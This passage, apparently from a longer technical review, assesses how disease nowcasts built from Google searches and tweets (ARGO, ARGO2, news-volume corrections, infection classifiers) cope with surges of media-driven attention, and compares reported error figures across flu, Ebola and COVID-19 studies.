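where $d_t$ is the gap between the search-based estimate and the historical forecast, $e_t$ is the gap between the CDC's figure and that forecast, and the sums run over the last 104 weeks with CDC figures. An ordinary week adds about 0.02 to the denominator and 0.01 to the numerator. A week of worry adds 0.48 to the denominator and nothing to the numerator.

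| Week of worry | True ILI | Searches alone imply | Weight on searches | Nowcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4% | 0.50 | 2.83% |
| 2 | 2% | 4% | 0.41 | 2.65% |
| 3 | 2% | 4% | 0.34 | 2.53% |
| 4 | 2% | 4% | 0.29 | 2.45% |
| 5 | 2% | 4% | 0.25 | 2.39% |
| 6 | 2% | 4% | 0.23 | 2.34% |

Refitting corrects nothing in the first week, because the CDC has not yet published a figure that conflicts with the search data. By the sixth week, the error has fallen by about 60 percent. Errors do not accumulate, because the historical terms use the CDC's figures rather than the model's own earlier estimates. But if the CDC stopped publishing, as it did during the 2025 shutdown, the weight would stay at one half.

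Suppose the worry ends and a real outbreak doubles ILI to 4 percent in week 7, a rise not predicted from past ILI data. Because the weight has dropped to 0.20, the nowcast is 2.3 percent, whereas the original weight would have given 2.8 percent. The six weeks of worry also stay in the 104-week window for two years, and they keep the weight low during that time unless searches become reliable again in later weeks.

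Small attention shifts are harder to correct. If worry raises searches by 20 percent, the weight is still 0.45 after six weeks and the nowcast is about 9 percent too high. The excess is too close to ordinary noise for a regression on two years of data to adjust for it.

### Results from 2009 to 2015

Yang and colleagues tested ARGO retrospectively on the weeks from March 29, 2009 to July 11, 2015. For each week, the only CDC figures they used were those for earlier weeks. They chose the queries from data up to March 2009 and chose them again in May 2010. The table gives each method's root mean squared error divided by the error from repeating the CDC's figure for the previous week, so a value below 1 means the method did better than repeating that figure. Root mean squared error counts large misses more heavily than small ones.

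| Period | ARGO | Lasso on searches | Flu Trends | Flu Trends + 3 weeks of ILI | 3 weeks of ILI | Error of repeating last week (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole period | 0.608 | 0.915 | 2.216 | 0.912 | 0.957 | 0.348 |
| H1N1, 2009 | 0.640 | 0.833 | 0.773 | 0.580 | 0.813 | 0.600 |
| 2010–11 | 0.596 | 0.881 | 1.110 | 0.602 | 0.794 | 0.339 |
| 2011–12 | 0.807 | 2.027 | 3.023 | 1.382 | 1.051 | 0.163 |
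| 2012–13 | 0.687 | 1.090 | 4.451 | 1.279 | 1.191 | 0.499 |
| 2013–14 | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.986 | 0.993 | 0.969 | 0.350 |
| 2014–15 | 0.438 | 0.663 | 0.700 | 0.906 | 0.928 | 0.465 |

*"Lasso on searches" is the method of Santillana and colleagues, refitted on a two-year window. "3 weeks of ILI" is an autoregression, a forecast from the three latest CDC figures.*

ARGO was the only method that was more accurate than last week's figure in every period. The only other model to outperform it in any period was Flu Trends combined with three weeks of ILI, in 2009. The Flu Trends estimates for that year may have had an unfair advantage, because Google had fitted the revised model to some of the same weeks. Over the whole period, ARGO's root mean squared error was 39 percent below that of last week's figure, but its average percentage error was only 21 percent below, so it helped most when there was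 a lot of illness.

Yang and colleagues also report relative efficiency, the mean squared error of a rival method divided by that of ARGO. It was 12.85 for Flu Trends (95 percent confidence interval 5.18 to 91.82), 2.40 for the autoregression (1.56 to 3.69), 2.17 for Flu Trends with the autoregression (1.23 to 4.53) and 2.02 for Lasso on searches (1.36 to 2.83). When they call ARGO twice as accurate, they are comparing squared errors. In percentage points, ARGO's typical error was about two thirds that of its closest rivals. The confidence intervals come from resampling the errors in blocks averaging a year. The test period contains only about six such blocks, so a few unusual seasons strongly affect the intervals.

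### The surge of 2012–13 and the onset of H1N1

The winter of 2012–13 is the most relevant season because it had the largest and longest surge in searches. ARGO's typical error that winter was 0.34 percentage points, compared with 0.50 for repeating the previous week's figure, 0.64 for Flu Trends with the autoregression, and 2.2 for Flu Trends alone. Adding official data to Flu Trends removed most of its error, but the result was still less accurate than repeating the previous week's figure.

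One reason is that the combined model had a single coefficient for all of Flu Trends. When the surge came, refitting could only reduce that coefficient, which also reduced the contribution of queries that were still tracking illness, whereas ARGO could drop some queries and keep others. The comparison is a little unfair to Lazer and colleagues, however, because this version leaves out a term in their model for Flu Trends' recent errors, which is well suited to correcting an overestimate that lasts for weeks. Kandula and Shaman later tested a correction that used both Flu Trends' estimates and the CDC's figures for recent weeks, so the model could compare the two. It reduced the mean squared error of Flu Trends by 44 percent overall and by 80 percent in 2012–13.

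The surge also affected ARGO, which missed the peak by one week, compared with two for Lasso on searches and about four for Flu Trends. Yang and colleagues attribute ARGO's quicker recovery to its ability to shift weight among past weeks of ILI as well as among queries. The following season was ARGO's best, with an error of 0.306 relative to last week's figure, even though the surge was still in its two-year window. The surge weeks evidently did no great harm, and they may have helped the regression identify the queries that worry had inflated.

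The speed of the official reports also matters. When Santillana and colleagues assumed that CDC data arrived after two weeks, the Lasso method had a typical error of 0.9 points that winter. Yang and colleagues assumed a delay of one week, and the method's error was about 0.54. Yang and colleagues also shortened the training window, so the faster data may not account for the whole difference.

ARGO made the opposite error at the start of the H1N1 pandemic. It underestimated ILI in the week ending May 2, 2009, because data from earlier springs pulled the estimate toward the usual low level. A week later, the refit had shifted weight from the historical terms to the search terms, and the estimates recovered.

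Yang and colleagues count this as a successful correction, and it was one when measured against the CDC's figure. But most of that week's rise in ILI probably reflected worried patients rather than new infections. Searches matched the CDC's figure better than past ILI data did, partly because the same news was driving both. ARGO's first, low estimate may therefore have been a better guide to how many people were infected than the recalibrated one. Recalibration removes the difference between a proxy signal and its reference measure, so it cannot correct an attention shift that moves both.

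### How much do the searches add?

Some critics doubt that nowcasting flu requires search data. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, tested the rule that this week's ILI will equal the latest figure from the CDC. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule's average error was 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Flu Trends. The rule has no coefficients to fit, it adapts to a new virus within a week, and curiosity searches cannot affect it. In their *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2022), they report that adding the latest trend reduced the average error only slightly. They also cite a mathematical result that, after an unnoticed shift in the average level of a series, the last observation gives an unbiased forecast for the next period, while the model that was best before the shift does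 not.

This is strong evidence against Flu Trends, but Katsikopoulos and colleagues did not test ARGO. Yang and colleagues did, and their baseline was the same rule, which uses last week's figure as the forecast. Its average error was again 0.20 points, compared with 0.37 for Flu Trends and 0.13 for ARGO. Moving from Flu Trends to last week's figure therefore achieves about 70 percent of the total improvement, nearly the same share as in the experiment by Lazer and colleagues. The critics are right that most of the gain comes from last week's figure, but ARGO removes about a third of the error that remains.

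ARGO's lead is larger under realistic conditions, when only the CDC's early, unrevised figures are available. When Katsikopoulos and colleagues used first releases, the average error of their rule rose from 0.20 to 0.27, though Flu Trends was still worse at 0.42. Yang and colleagues repeated their own test with the figures available at the time. The root mean squared error of repeating last week's figure rose from 0.348 to 0.385 points, but ARGO's rose only from about 0.212 to 0.218. Search data don't depend on late reports from clinics, but they are also noisy. Google Trends returns slightly different numbers for the same past weeks depending on when they are downloaded, and across 25 downloads in April 2015 ARGO's error varied by about 6 percent.

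ARGO also beat the autoregression by 36 percent, but that margin does not measure the value of the searches alone. ARGO used 52 past weeks of data and the autoregression used three, so some of the difference could come from capturing the yearly cycle. An autoregression on 52 weeks is a fairer comparison. *Improved state-level influenza nowcasting in the United States leveraging Internet-based data* uses one for this reason and finds that ARGO does better, although that version of ARGO also used electronic health records.

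The correlation between estimated and actual weekly changes in ILI is better evidence, because a forecast can stay close to ILI simply by trailing a week behind it. Over the whole period, this correlation was 0.76 for ARGO, 0.44 for last week's figure and 0.39 for the autoregression. The two methods that used no past ILI as an input did almost as well as ARGO, with 0.71 for Flu Trends and 0.69 for Lasso on searches. The information about what had changed each week must therefore have come largely from the searches. In 2012–13, the correlation was 0.01 for the autoregression, 0.53 for ARGO and 0.50 for Flu Trends. Even in this season, its worst, Flu Trends contained useful information about the direction of the epidemic, though its estimates of the level were far off.

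ARGO's advantage in that winter is less certain than the original results suggest. Ning, Hussain and Wang (2024), in *Incorporating connectivity among Internet search data for enhanced influenza-like illness tracking*, ran ARGO again with newly downloaded search data and a longer list of queries. From March 2009 to March 2020 its root mean squared error was 0.261 points, compared with 0.352 for using the previous week's figure, so it helps in general. In 2012–13 the errors were 0.455 and 0.499, a lead of 9 percent instead of the original 31. In 2017–18, a severe season, the lead was 68 percent. Ning and colleagues also tested a version that can discard whole groups of related queries at once. It was more accurate than ARGO over the whole period but slightly worse in 2012–13, even though discarding groups seems well suited to filtering out searches driven by worry about a single subject.

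In both sets of results, recalibration kept ARGO from failing as badly as Flu Trends had. It is much less clear that the search data helped much during the surge itself, since a forecaster who ignored it and repeated the CDC's latest figure might have done nearly as well.

### ARGO2 and the ten regions

Health officials make many of their decisions locally, where the data are worse because fewer clinics report and Google returns zeros for many queries in smaller populations. Ning, Yang and Kou (2019), in *Accurate regional influenza epidemics tracking using Internet search data*, adapted ARGO to the ten regions that the US health department uses. Their model, ARGO2, first estimates ILI in each region from that region's searches alone and runs ARGO for the whole country. It then predicts each region's change since last week from the previous week's change, the regional search estimate and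 the national estimate. The weights in this step depend on how closely ILI in the different regions has risen and fallen together over the last two years.

From March 2009 to March 2018, ARGO2's mean squared error was 0.149, compared with 0.231 for repeating last week's figure and 0.212 for a joint autoregression across all ten regions. The final season, 2017–18, is especially useful evidence because Ning and colleagues froze the method in December 2016 and so could not have adjusted it to suit that winter, whereas ARGO's designers knew about the 2012–13 failure from the start. ARGO2's error that season was 0.278, compared with 0.669 for repeating last week's figure. *Use Internet search data to accurately track state level influenza epidemics* (Yang, Ning and Kou, 2021) extended the approach to individual states.

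Combining regions can reduce the effect of a local scare on the estimates, because searches in the other nine regions will not show the same rise. But ARGO2's second step assumes that the errors of the regional search estimates are independent of each other and of the error in the national estimate. A story that leads the television news nationwide pushes all these estimates up together, and the model then treats their agreement as confirmation. In 2012–13, ARGO2's mean squared error was 24 percent lower than that from using the previous week's figure as the estimate, compared with 35 percent lower over the whole period.

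## 2013–2026: News volume as a covariate

Recalibration cannot correct a nowcast until official figures have shown it to be wrong. News stories, by contrast, are countable on the day they appear, so they might expose an attention shift while it is happening. A news covariate is a measure of news volume that a model uses to absorb the part of a proxy signal that coverage explains. In its simplest form, with $S_t$ for searches and $M_t$ for news volume, the nowcast becomes

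$$\text{ILI}_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 S_t - \beta_2 M_t$$

Google followed the same idea after its 2012–13 overestimate, when it planned to damp flu queries during heavy news coverage. InformationWeek's *How Google Flu Trends Blew It* reported that this damping and Elastic Net together would have brought that season's estimates within about one percentage point of the CDC's figures. But in Google's own comparison, Elastic Net alone was off by an average of 1.1 points, so the damping may have added very little. A year later, Stefansen (2014) announced another model in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*. *The new thing in Google Flu Trends is traditional data* (2014) reported that this model used the CDC's own data.

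$\beta_2$ is hard to estimate because heavy coverage is rare. Dukic, David and Lauderdale (2011), in *Internet Queries and Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus Surveillance*, had already run into this problem with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many common antibiotics. They compared searches for "MRSA" or "staph" with the share of hospital stays that involved an MRSA diagnosis, quarter by quarter from 2004 to 2008. In October 2007, a CDC report on MRSA deaths drove weekly news stories to 719, from a previous maximum of 130. Searches alone explained 33 percent of the variation in that share. Adding news counts raised this to 41 percent, but the improvement could easily be chance (p = 0.18) because there were fewer than 20 quarters of data and only one big burst of news.

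Dukic and colleagues therefore dropped the news counts and added separate terms for the last quarter of 2007 and for 2008. The final model's estimates correlated at 0.93 with the actual rates. But a term that applies to a single quarter makes the model fit that quarter perfectly, whatever people searched for, so adding it has the same effect as deleting the quarter from the data. The term would have been useful in October 2007, but nobody could have known its value then.

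Liang and Scammon (2013), in *Incidence of Online Health Information Search*, compared weekly flu searches in US states from 2004 to 2011 with influenza-like illness and the number of flu stories per million residents. News explained about 7 percent of the variation in searches for "flu symptoms" beyond what illness explained, and about 1 percent for "flu shots". These figures could understate the effect of news because they leave out any variation that news and illness both explain.

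### Ebola in the United States, 2014

In the autumn of 2014, Americans searched for Ebola about as intensely as they had searched for flu at the start of the 2009 pandemic. By the end of October, laboratories had confirmed only four cases in the country. Almost none of the searches came from people with the disease, so the need-driven part of the signal was close to zero and researchers could observe the attention-driven part directly.

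Towers, Afzal and colleagues (2015), in *Mass Media and the Contagion of Fear*, used six weeks of these data to model how television coverage drives searches. They treated interest as an infection that people catch from news videos. Let $X$ be the number of people who might still search, $Y$ the number whom a video has made curious, $Z$ the number who have searched and lost interest, $V$ the number of Ebola videos per day on the Fox News and MSNBC websites, and $n$ the US population. Then

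$$\frac{dX}{dt} = -\beta V \frac{X}{n}, \qquad \frac{dY}{dt} = \beta V \frac{X}{n} - \gamma Y, \qquad \frac{dZ}{dt} = \gamma Y$$

Here $\beta$ measures how contagious a video is, $1/\gamma$ is the average delay between seeing a video and searching, and $\gamma Y$ is the number of searches per day. A fuller version of the model let people catch interest from each other and regain it after losing it. Towers and colleagues dropped both features because they found no significant evidence of either in the data.

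The table compares this model with a linear regression of searches on the number of videos. The last two columns come from fitting each model to the first three weeks and predicting the other three.

| Search | Total in six weeks | Searches per video at the start | $R^2$, all weeks: contagion / linear | $R^2$, predicted weeks: contagion | $R^2$, predicted weeks: linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
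| "Ebola" | 26.1 million | 22,000 | 0.73 / 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| "Ebola symptoms" | 4.24 million | 4,000 | 0.76 / 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| "Do I have Ebola" | 22,200 | 25 | 0.75 / 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.15 |

The linear regression's predictions tended to be too low at the beginning and too high at the end, because it doesn't account for people losing interest. In the contagion model, the people who might search for "Ebola" made up about 12 percent of the population at the start, or roughly 38 million. Each person searches once, so after 26 million searches only about a third of them remained, and a video at the end of October produced around 7,000 searches, compared with 22,000 at the start. A news covariate with a fixed coefficient would therefore subtract too little early in a scare and too much later.

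The model uses two networks' videos as a proxy for all coverage, so the figure of 22,000 includes the effect of newspapers, other channels and the events themselves. Towers and colleagues checked whether searches might instead have driven coverage. When they reversed the roles of videos and searches in the model, $R^2$ fell from 0.65–0.76 to 0.32–0.41 across the three searches and two sets of tweets. They also ran Granger tests, which check whether one series improves forecasts of another that already use the second series' own past. Videos helped to forecast the next day's activity in three of the five series, but neither searches nor tweets helped to forecast videos in any of the five.

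### A correction without a reference measure

With Ebola, researchers knew that the need-driven part was almost zero. In early 2020, nobody knew how many people had COVID-19, and researchers had no past seasons to fit a regression on. *Real-time estimation of disease activity in emerging outbreaks using internet search information* describes both problems as typical of new outbreaks, which allow little time for calibration and attract heavy coverage.

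Lampos and colleagues designed their COVID-19 correction for this situation. They first built a daily search score, $g_t$, from searches for 19 symptoms, weighted by how often each had occurred among 381 early British patients, and from searches that named the disease. Their news measure, $m_t$, was the share of each country's news articles that mentioned COVID-19. The correction then has five steps:

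1. Using the last 56 days, fit a model that forecasts the score from its values on the two previous days: $g_t = w_1 g_{t-1} + w_2 g_{t-2} + b_1$.
2. Fit a second model to the same days, adding the news share on the day itself and on the two previous days.
3. Use both models to forecast the next day's score, which neither has seen, and record the absolute errors, $\epsilon_1$ without news and $\epsilon_2$ with news.
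4. If news reduced the error, set the share of the score to keep at $\gamma = \epsilon_2/\epsilon_1$. If it did not, keep the whole score, so $\gamma = 1$.
5. Smooth $\gamma$ with a harmonic mean over seven days, and multiply the score by the result.

Suppose the score is 0.50. The model without news had forecast 0.40 and the model with news 0.42, so the errors are 0.10 and 0.08, and the second error is 0.8 times the first. Ignoring the smoothing, the method keeps 80 percent of the score, or 0.40, and attributes the remaining 0.10 to concern.

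### Why the ratio is not a causal share

The ratio measures how much news improves a forecast. As an estimate of the share of searches that news caused, it can be much too high or much too low.

If worried people produce nearly all the searches at a high and steady rate, yesterday's score predicts today's very well, news doesn't improve the prediction, and the method wrongly keeps the whole signal. The Ebola searches show how large this error could be. The method should have kept practically none of the signal, but $\gamma$ reaches zero only if the model with news forecasts the next day's searches perfectly. Even in the contagion model, which allowed for boredom, television coverage left about a quarter of the variation in the Ebola searches unexplained.

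The ratio can also fall when news has no influence on searches. An outbreak that raises both coverage and searches makes news a useful predictor of searches, even if every searcher is ill. The method also applies the ratio to a day's entire score, although the errors used to calculate it concern only the part of that score that the previous two days did not predict.

The cap at 1 introduces a further bias, because it can make the method remove signal by chance even when news has no predictive value. For example, the errors might be 0.10 without news and 0.08 with it on one day, then 0.08 and 0.10 on the next. The ratios are 0.8 and 1.25, but the cap lowers the second to 1, so the average share kept is 0.9 and the method removes a tenth of the signal.

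### Results from the first wave

Lampos and colleagues applied the correction to eight countries from September 2019 to May 2020. It lowered the search score by an average of 16.4 percent in the two weeks on either side of each country's peak, and by 3.3 percent at other times. They take the difference as a sign that the extent of the media's influence is associated with the estimated prevalence of the disease. Given the cap, chance could account for some of the 3.3 percent. Infections were rising fast around the peaks, so some of the 16.4 percent may be real signal.

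General practices in England provided an independent measure by swabbing patients for the virus, including many without COVID-19 symptoms. The weekly share testing positive was a better guide to infection in the community than the official case count. The table gives each search score's correlation with that share.

| Search score | Correlation with swab positivity |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.816 |
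| Corrected for news | 0.855 |
| Model trained on Italian cases | 0.954 |

For the last model, Lampos and colleagues used confirmed cases in Italy, where the epidemic was further along, as the reference measure. They fitted the relation between Italian searches and those cases, then matched each Italian query to an English one for the same symptom. The regression could give little weight to queries that had not tracked Italian cases, whatever the reason, whereas the news correction shrinks the whole score by one factor.

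Timing explains some of the gap between 0.855 and 0.954. The scores built without case data ran at least a week ahead of the swab results, which lowers a same-week correlation. The comparison also covers only one wave, and any series that rises and falls at about the right time will correlate highly over a single wave. Still, borrowed case data produced a much larger gain than the small one from the news correction.

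The correction also shortened the score's average lead over confirmed cases from 18.4 days to 16.7. Lampos and colleagues suggest that people in most countries were worried before infections rose quickly, in which case the extra 1.7 days were a false warning. But if some early searchers were ill and unable to get a test, the correction removed part of a real warning. Public Health England included the scores in its weekly surveillance reports, where officials read them alongside other sources and treated a fall in searches as an early sign that distancing was working.

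### Outbreaks cause news

Subtracting news from searches removes real signal whenever illness drives the news. Suppose, in another invented example, that each percentage point of ILI produces 10 searches and each unit of news produces another 10. Coverage rises by one unit for every point of ILI, and it also varies for unrelated reasons, $U_t$:

$$S_t = 10\,\text{ILI}_t + 10\,M_t, \qquad M_t = \text{ILI}_t + U_t$$

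Let $U_t$ be independent of illness and equally variable. An analyst who has no data on illness regresses searches on news to find out how much to subtract. The slope is

$$10 + 10 \times \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\text{ILI}, M)}{\operatorname{Var}(M)} = 10 + 10 \times \frac{1}{2} = 15$$

The true effect of news is 10. The regression adds another 5 because news is partly a measure of illness. The corrected signal is then

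$$S_t - 15 M_t = 5\,\text{ILI}_t - 5\,U_t$$

A real outbreak that raises ILI by one point now raises the corrected signal by 5 instead of 10. A scare without illness lowers it by 5, as if people were recovering.

A reference measure solves the problem in this example. Regressing ILI on both searches and news gives the exact relationship, $\text{ILI}_t = 0.1\,S_t - M_t$. This works only because coverage sometimes moved independently of illness. If $U_t$ never varied, searches and news would always move together, and no regression could separate their effects.

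News coverage depends on how much illness there is, often with a delay. In the 2017–18 Dutch flu season, influenza-like illness peaked five weeks before the number of news reports did, according to *Media Reports as a Source for Monitoring Impact of Influenza*. A correction based on the same week's news would have barely reduced search volume at the height of the epidemic and reduced it heavily afterward, making the season seem to end too soon.

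Some searches prompted by news are also worth keeping. *Google Trends as a Predictive Tool for COVID-19 Vaccinations in Italy* (Rovetta, 2022) compared searches for "vaccine reservation" with vaccinations from November 2020 to November 2021. Searches predicted the ranking of weeks by vaccinations six weeks later with a squared correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.29 for a leading newspaper's headlines. Rovetta notes that the searches would be useful even if news had prompted them, since the forecast should count a person who reads about a vaccine, looks up how to book it and then gets it. Subtracting the effect of news would remove that person's search from the data.

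The same difficulty arises outside medicine. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether harm from deepfakes, realistic fake images or recordings made with AI, was becoming more common or only more visible. They analyzed 296 incidents from a database built on media reports and used Google searches for "deepfake" as the attention covariate. After they adjusted for this and for the availability of deepfake software, the series shifted upward in March 2022, a year before the surge in the raw counts. The shift persisted when they varied several other settings of the model. However, real harm also makes people search for "deepfake", so the covariate may have absorbed some of it. The checks cannot show whether it did, and no official count of deepfake incidents exists for comparison.

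California requires companies to report every collision involving their self-driving cars, so an official record exists for these incidents. Abraham and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.123 between monthly incident counts in the media-based database and those in the mandatory reports. They did not adjust for media attention here, so the result does not test the covariate. It does show that counts based on news coverage may be a poor measure of the underlying events.

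### Do searches follow the news or precede it?

An analyst cannot rely on the order of events to separate the influence of news, because news does not always come first. Rovetta describes how that order can mislead. An outbreak causes a burst of news, the news causes searches, and a week later the official case count rises. Searches then seem to have predicted the cases, although nobody searched because of illness.

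Ricotta, Lawler and colleagues (2026), in *Search Interest in Alleged COVID-19 Treatments During the Pandemic*, compared daily searches and local news coverage for hydroxychloroquine, ivermectin and remdesivir in US states from 2019 to 2022. For days with any searches, they estimated how much search interest rose with coverage, then swapped the two series to estimate the reverse relationship. The table shows the same-day results.

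| Drug | Rise in searches with more news | Rise in news with more searches |
|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine | 21.3% | 30.4% |
| Ivermectin | 18.3% | about 16% |
| Remdesivir | 12.8% | 8.4% |

Ricotta and colleagues conclude that, for all three drugs, searches influenced news much less than news influenced searches. Their figures for remdesivir fit that conclusion, but those for ivermectin are nearly equal in both directions, and those for hydroxychloroquine show a larger influence of searches on news. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because a typical change in news coverage differs from a typical change in search interest.

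The delayed effects are a little more informative. The odds of any searches were 2.37 times as high on the day of local hydroxychloroquine coverage and 3.48 times as high a day later, whereas the odds of coverage associated with searches were highest on the same day and then declined. One would expect this pattern if news usually came first. However, the regressions adjusted for each state's politics, rurality and social vulnerability, but apparently not for searches on previous days. When interest lasts for several days, yesterday's news will be associated with today's searches even if the same event, such as a presidential remark, prompted both. An earlier version of the study, *Search interest in alleged COVID-19 treatments over the pandemic period*, described the relationship as "truly bidirectional" and made no causal claim, which is the safer reading.

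In *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series*, Velichko and Mahmoud (2026) accounted for lasting interest by first forecasting each series up to 14 days ahead from its own previous 14 days. They then added the other series to the forecast and measured the change in error. They repeated this over hundreds of overlapping 400-day periods.

| Series added | Series forecast (US) | Average change in error |
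|---|---|---|
| Searches for "covid symptoms" | Patients in hospital | 1.7% larger |
| Patients in hospital | Searches for "covid symptoms" | 10% larger |
| Searches for "loss of smell" | Reported cases | 9.9% smaller |
| Reported cases | Searches for "loss of smell" | 1.8% larger |

On average, symptom searches did not improve forecasts of the number of patients in hospital, nor did patient numbers improve forecasts of searches. Searches did reduce the forecast error in 57 percent of the periods. Searches for "loss of smell" were more useful, reducing the error of 14-day-ahead forecasts by about 18 percent.

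Velichko and Mahmoud describe two routes that could link these searches to cases. In one, people lose their sense of smell, search for the symptom, take a test and later appear in the case count. In the other, rising cases lead to news about the symptom, and healthy people look it up. Adding cases did not improve predictions of searches, which favors the first route. But Velichko and Mahmoud make no causal claim, and without news data, their study cannot rule out the sequence Rovetta describes, in which news prompts searches before the official count catches up.

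### Coverage of an outbreak elsewhere

To measure the effect of attention, an analyst needs news coverage that changes for reasons unrelated to local illness, such as an outbreak in another country. In the invented example above, suppose a foreign outbreak raises local coverage by two units while local ILI stays the same. Searches rise by 20, so the analyst correctly estimates that each unit of news adds 10 searches. Subtracting $10\,M_t$ then leaves $10\,\text{ILI}_t$, the part of search volume driven by need.

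*Cancer Internet Search Activity on a Major Search Engine, United States 2001-2003* suggests that the largest spike in US searches for "prostate cancer" in 2003 came mainly from news coverage in Australia. The American response to Ebola was broadly similar, because the epidemic itself was in West Africa.

Lampos and colleagues tried a version of this test with COVID-19. Italy had the first major outbreak in Europe, so they used Granger tests to see whether that outbreak had raised searches in the other countries. The tests found no such effect for more than 70 percent of the search terms, and they concluded that most of their signal reflected infection. But that percentage counts terms rather than searches. A few very popular terms could account for much of the signal, and terms that named the disease had the largest weight in the score. The virus was also already spreading from Italy to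 some of these countries, so local infections could have raised searches at the same time as the Italian news.

Even a clean foreign scare gives only an approximate value for $\beta_2$. People probably react more strongly to a story about their own town than to one about another continent, so a correction based on the foreign estimate would subtract too little when the disease arrives. If the public has already lost interest by then, as it did with Ebola within a month, the same correction would subtract too much.

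## 2013–2021: Selecting signals that attention moves least

An analyst who builds the nowcast only from messages or search terms whose volume barely changes with the news does not need to estimate how strongly people react to it. ARGO drops queries automatically, but based on how well they fit the last two years of data, which may not include a surge of attention.

### Reports of illness and talk about illness

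A search for "flu" looks the same whether the person is ill or curious, but a tweet often makes the difference clear. Lamb, Paul and Dredze (2013), in *Separating Fact from Fear*, trained classifiers to distinguish tweets that report an infection from those that only express awareness, such as a fear of catching flu. Another classifier separated tweets about the author from tweets about someone else.

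Three online workers labeled each tweet in the training data. The researchers discarded the work of unreliable labelers, which left a fifth of the tweets without labels. They then checked the remaining labels by hand and changed 13.5 percent of them. In the final set of 11,990 tweets, 53 percent of the labels were for infection and 47 percent for awareness.

Single words are a poor guide, since the parent of a sick child may also write "flu" and "worried". The classifiers therefore used sequences of up to three words, lists of related words (such as "afraid", "scared" and "nervous") and simple grammar, such as "flu" before the first verb, which suggested awareness. The infection classifier scored 0.80 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of flagged tweets that are true reports) and recall (the share of true reports that the classifier finds). Word sequences alone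 scored 0.79, so the grammar added little.

*National and Local Influenza Surveillance through Twitter* (Broniatowski, Paul and Dredze, 2013) describes a similar system that ran live in 2012–13, the winter of Google Flu Trends' largest overestimate. The system filtered tweets for health, then for flu, then for infection, and divided the number left each week by the total volume of tweets. The labeled flu tweets all came from earlier seasons. The table gives both studies' correlations with the CDC's figures for influenza-like illness (ILI).

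| Signal | 2009–10 | 2011–12 | 2012–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets with flu keywords | 0.977 | 0.660 | 0.75 |
| All tweets classified as about flu | 0.983 | 0.725 | – |
| Tweets reporting an infection | 0.990 | 0.799 | 0.93 |
| Tweets reporting the author's own infection | 0.975 | 0.666 | – |
| Google Flu Trends | 0.993 | 0.883 | 0.95 |

*The last figure for Flu Trends is the square root of the R² that Olson and colleagues calculated.*

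Flu Trends had an even higher correlation while its estimates were double the CDC's, so a correlation of 0.93 doesn't prove that the filter prevented an overestimate. The weeks of heavy news coverage are better evidence. Keyword tweets jumped after a CDC announcement on December 3, during heavy coverage of the epidemic around January 1, and after a press conference about bird flu in China on April 5. Infection tweets rose slightly or not at all. In the 13 weeks when ILI changed more than usual, the infection count moved in the right direction 11 times and the keyword count six times. In a blind test by New York City's health department, infection tweets had a correlation of 0.88 with emergency visits, compared with 0.72 for keyword tweets.

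*Towards Real-Time Measurement of Public Epidemic Awareness* compared tweets from the same winter that indicated infection with those that indicated awareness. Awareness varied little from region to region, unlike infection, and seemed to follow the news media. One would expect this pattern if the classifiers had separated awareness from infection.

### How much talk gets through the filter

A filter that makes mistakes lets part of a surge through. Let $I_t$ be the number of tweets that report an infection and $C_t$ the number of other tweets about flu. The filtered count is

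$$F_t = r\,I_t + f\,C_t$$

where $r$ is the share of true reports that the filter keeps and $f$ is the share of other tweets that it keeps by mistake. The infection filter of Broniatowski and colleagues had a precision of 74 percent on labeled tweets, so about 26 of every 100 tweets it kept were errors. If a scare doubled the number of errors, the count would rise by 26 percent without any new illness.

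Something like this may have happened on June 11, 2009, when the World Health Organization declared a flu pandemic. Lamb and colleagues found that awareness tweets rose 282 percent that day and infection tweets rose 53 percent. Illness can't have increased by half overnight, but misclassified awareness tweets could account for the entire rise if they were a quarter of the infection count.

Culotta (2010), in *Detecting influenza outbreaks by analyzing Twitter messages*, had tested this weakness with simulated false alarms. The classifier, trained on only 206 messages, did not improve the fit to the CDC's figures in ordinary weeks. Culotta then added as many as 100,000 messages from news services and similar sources to five weeks of data. Counting only messages with at least a 50 percent probability of reporting illness reduced the mean squared error by 70 percent compared with keywords. Summing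 the probabilities reduced it by only 55 percent, because a news item with a 30 percent probability still adds 0.3 to the count. With 100,000 extra messages, every method produced a false epidemic.

Culotta also found that in the 2009–10 season, messages containing "flu shot" had a correlation above 0.90 with ILI, although a vaccine recall could sharply increase their number without any rise in illness. "Fever" performed poorly because teenagers were writing about "Bieber fever".

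Better language models have not yet produced a clear improvement. *Real-Time Influenza Surveillance Using DeepSeek-Augmented BERT Classification on Chinese Social Media* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the large language model DeepSeek to label 2,500 posts from the Chinese network Weibo, then trained a smaller model on those labels. The smaller model classified 30 percent of 99,158 posts as reports of illness in the person posting or their close family. Weekly changes in that count had a correlation of 0.523 with changes in official ILI in Guangdong province in 2025, compared with 0.481 for keywords. The difference could easily be chance, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the first figure was 0.268 to 0.710. Both methods also used data that excluded news reports, so the comparison is a weak test of what happens in a scare.

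When flu is in the news, people with a cold may be more likely to call it flu, or to post about it at all, and even a perfect classifier would not remove this effect.

### Sorting search terms by their history

Searches contain too few words for this kind of classification, but their timing can be informative. Mesquita and colleagues used the 2009 pandemic as a natural experiment, an event that separates two causes without a researcher's intervention. US news coverage peaked in April and cases in the autumn, so a term's time course that year gives some indication of which one it follows. The method has five steps:

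1. Take weekly US search volumes for 49 flu-related terms during the pandemic and rescale each from 0 to 100, so that only the shape of its curve matters.
2. Measure the distance between every pair of terms, $d_{jk} = \sqrt{\sum_t (x_{j,t} - x_{k,t})^2}$, where $x_{j,t}$ is the rescaled volume of term $j$ in week $t$.
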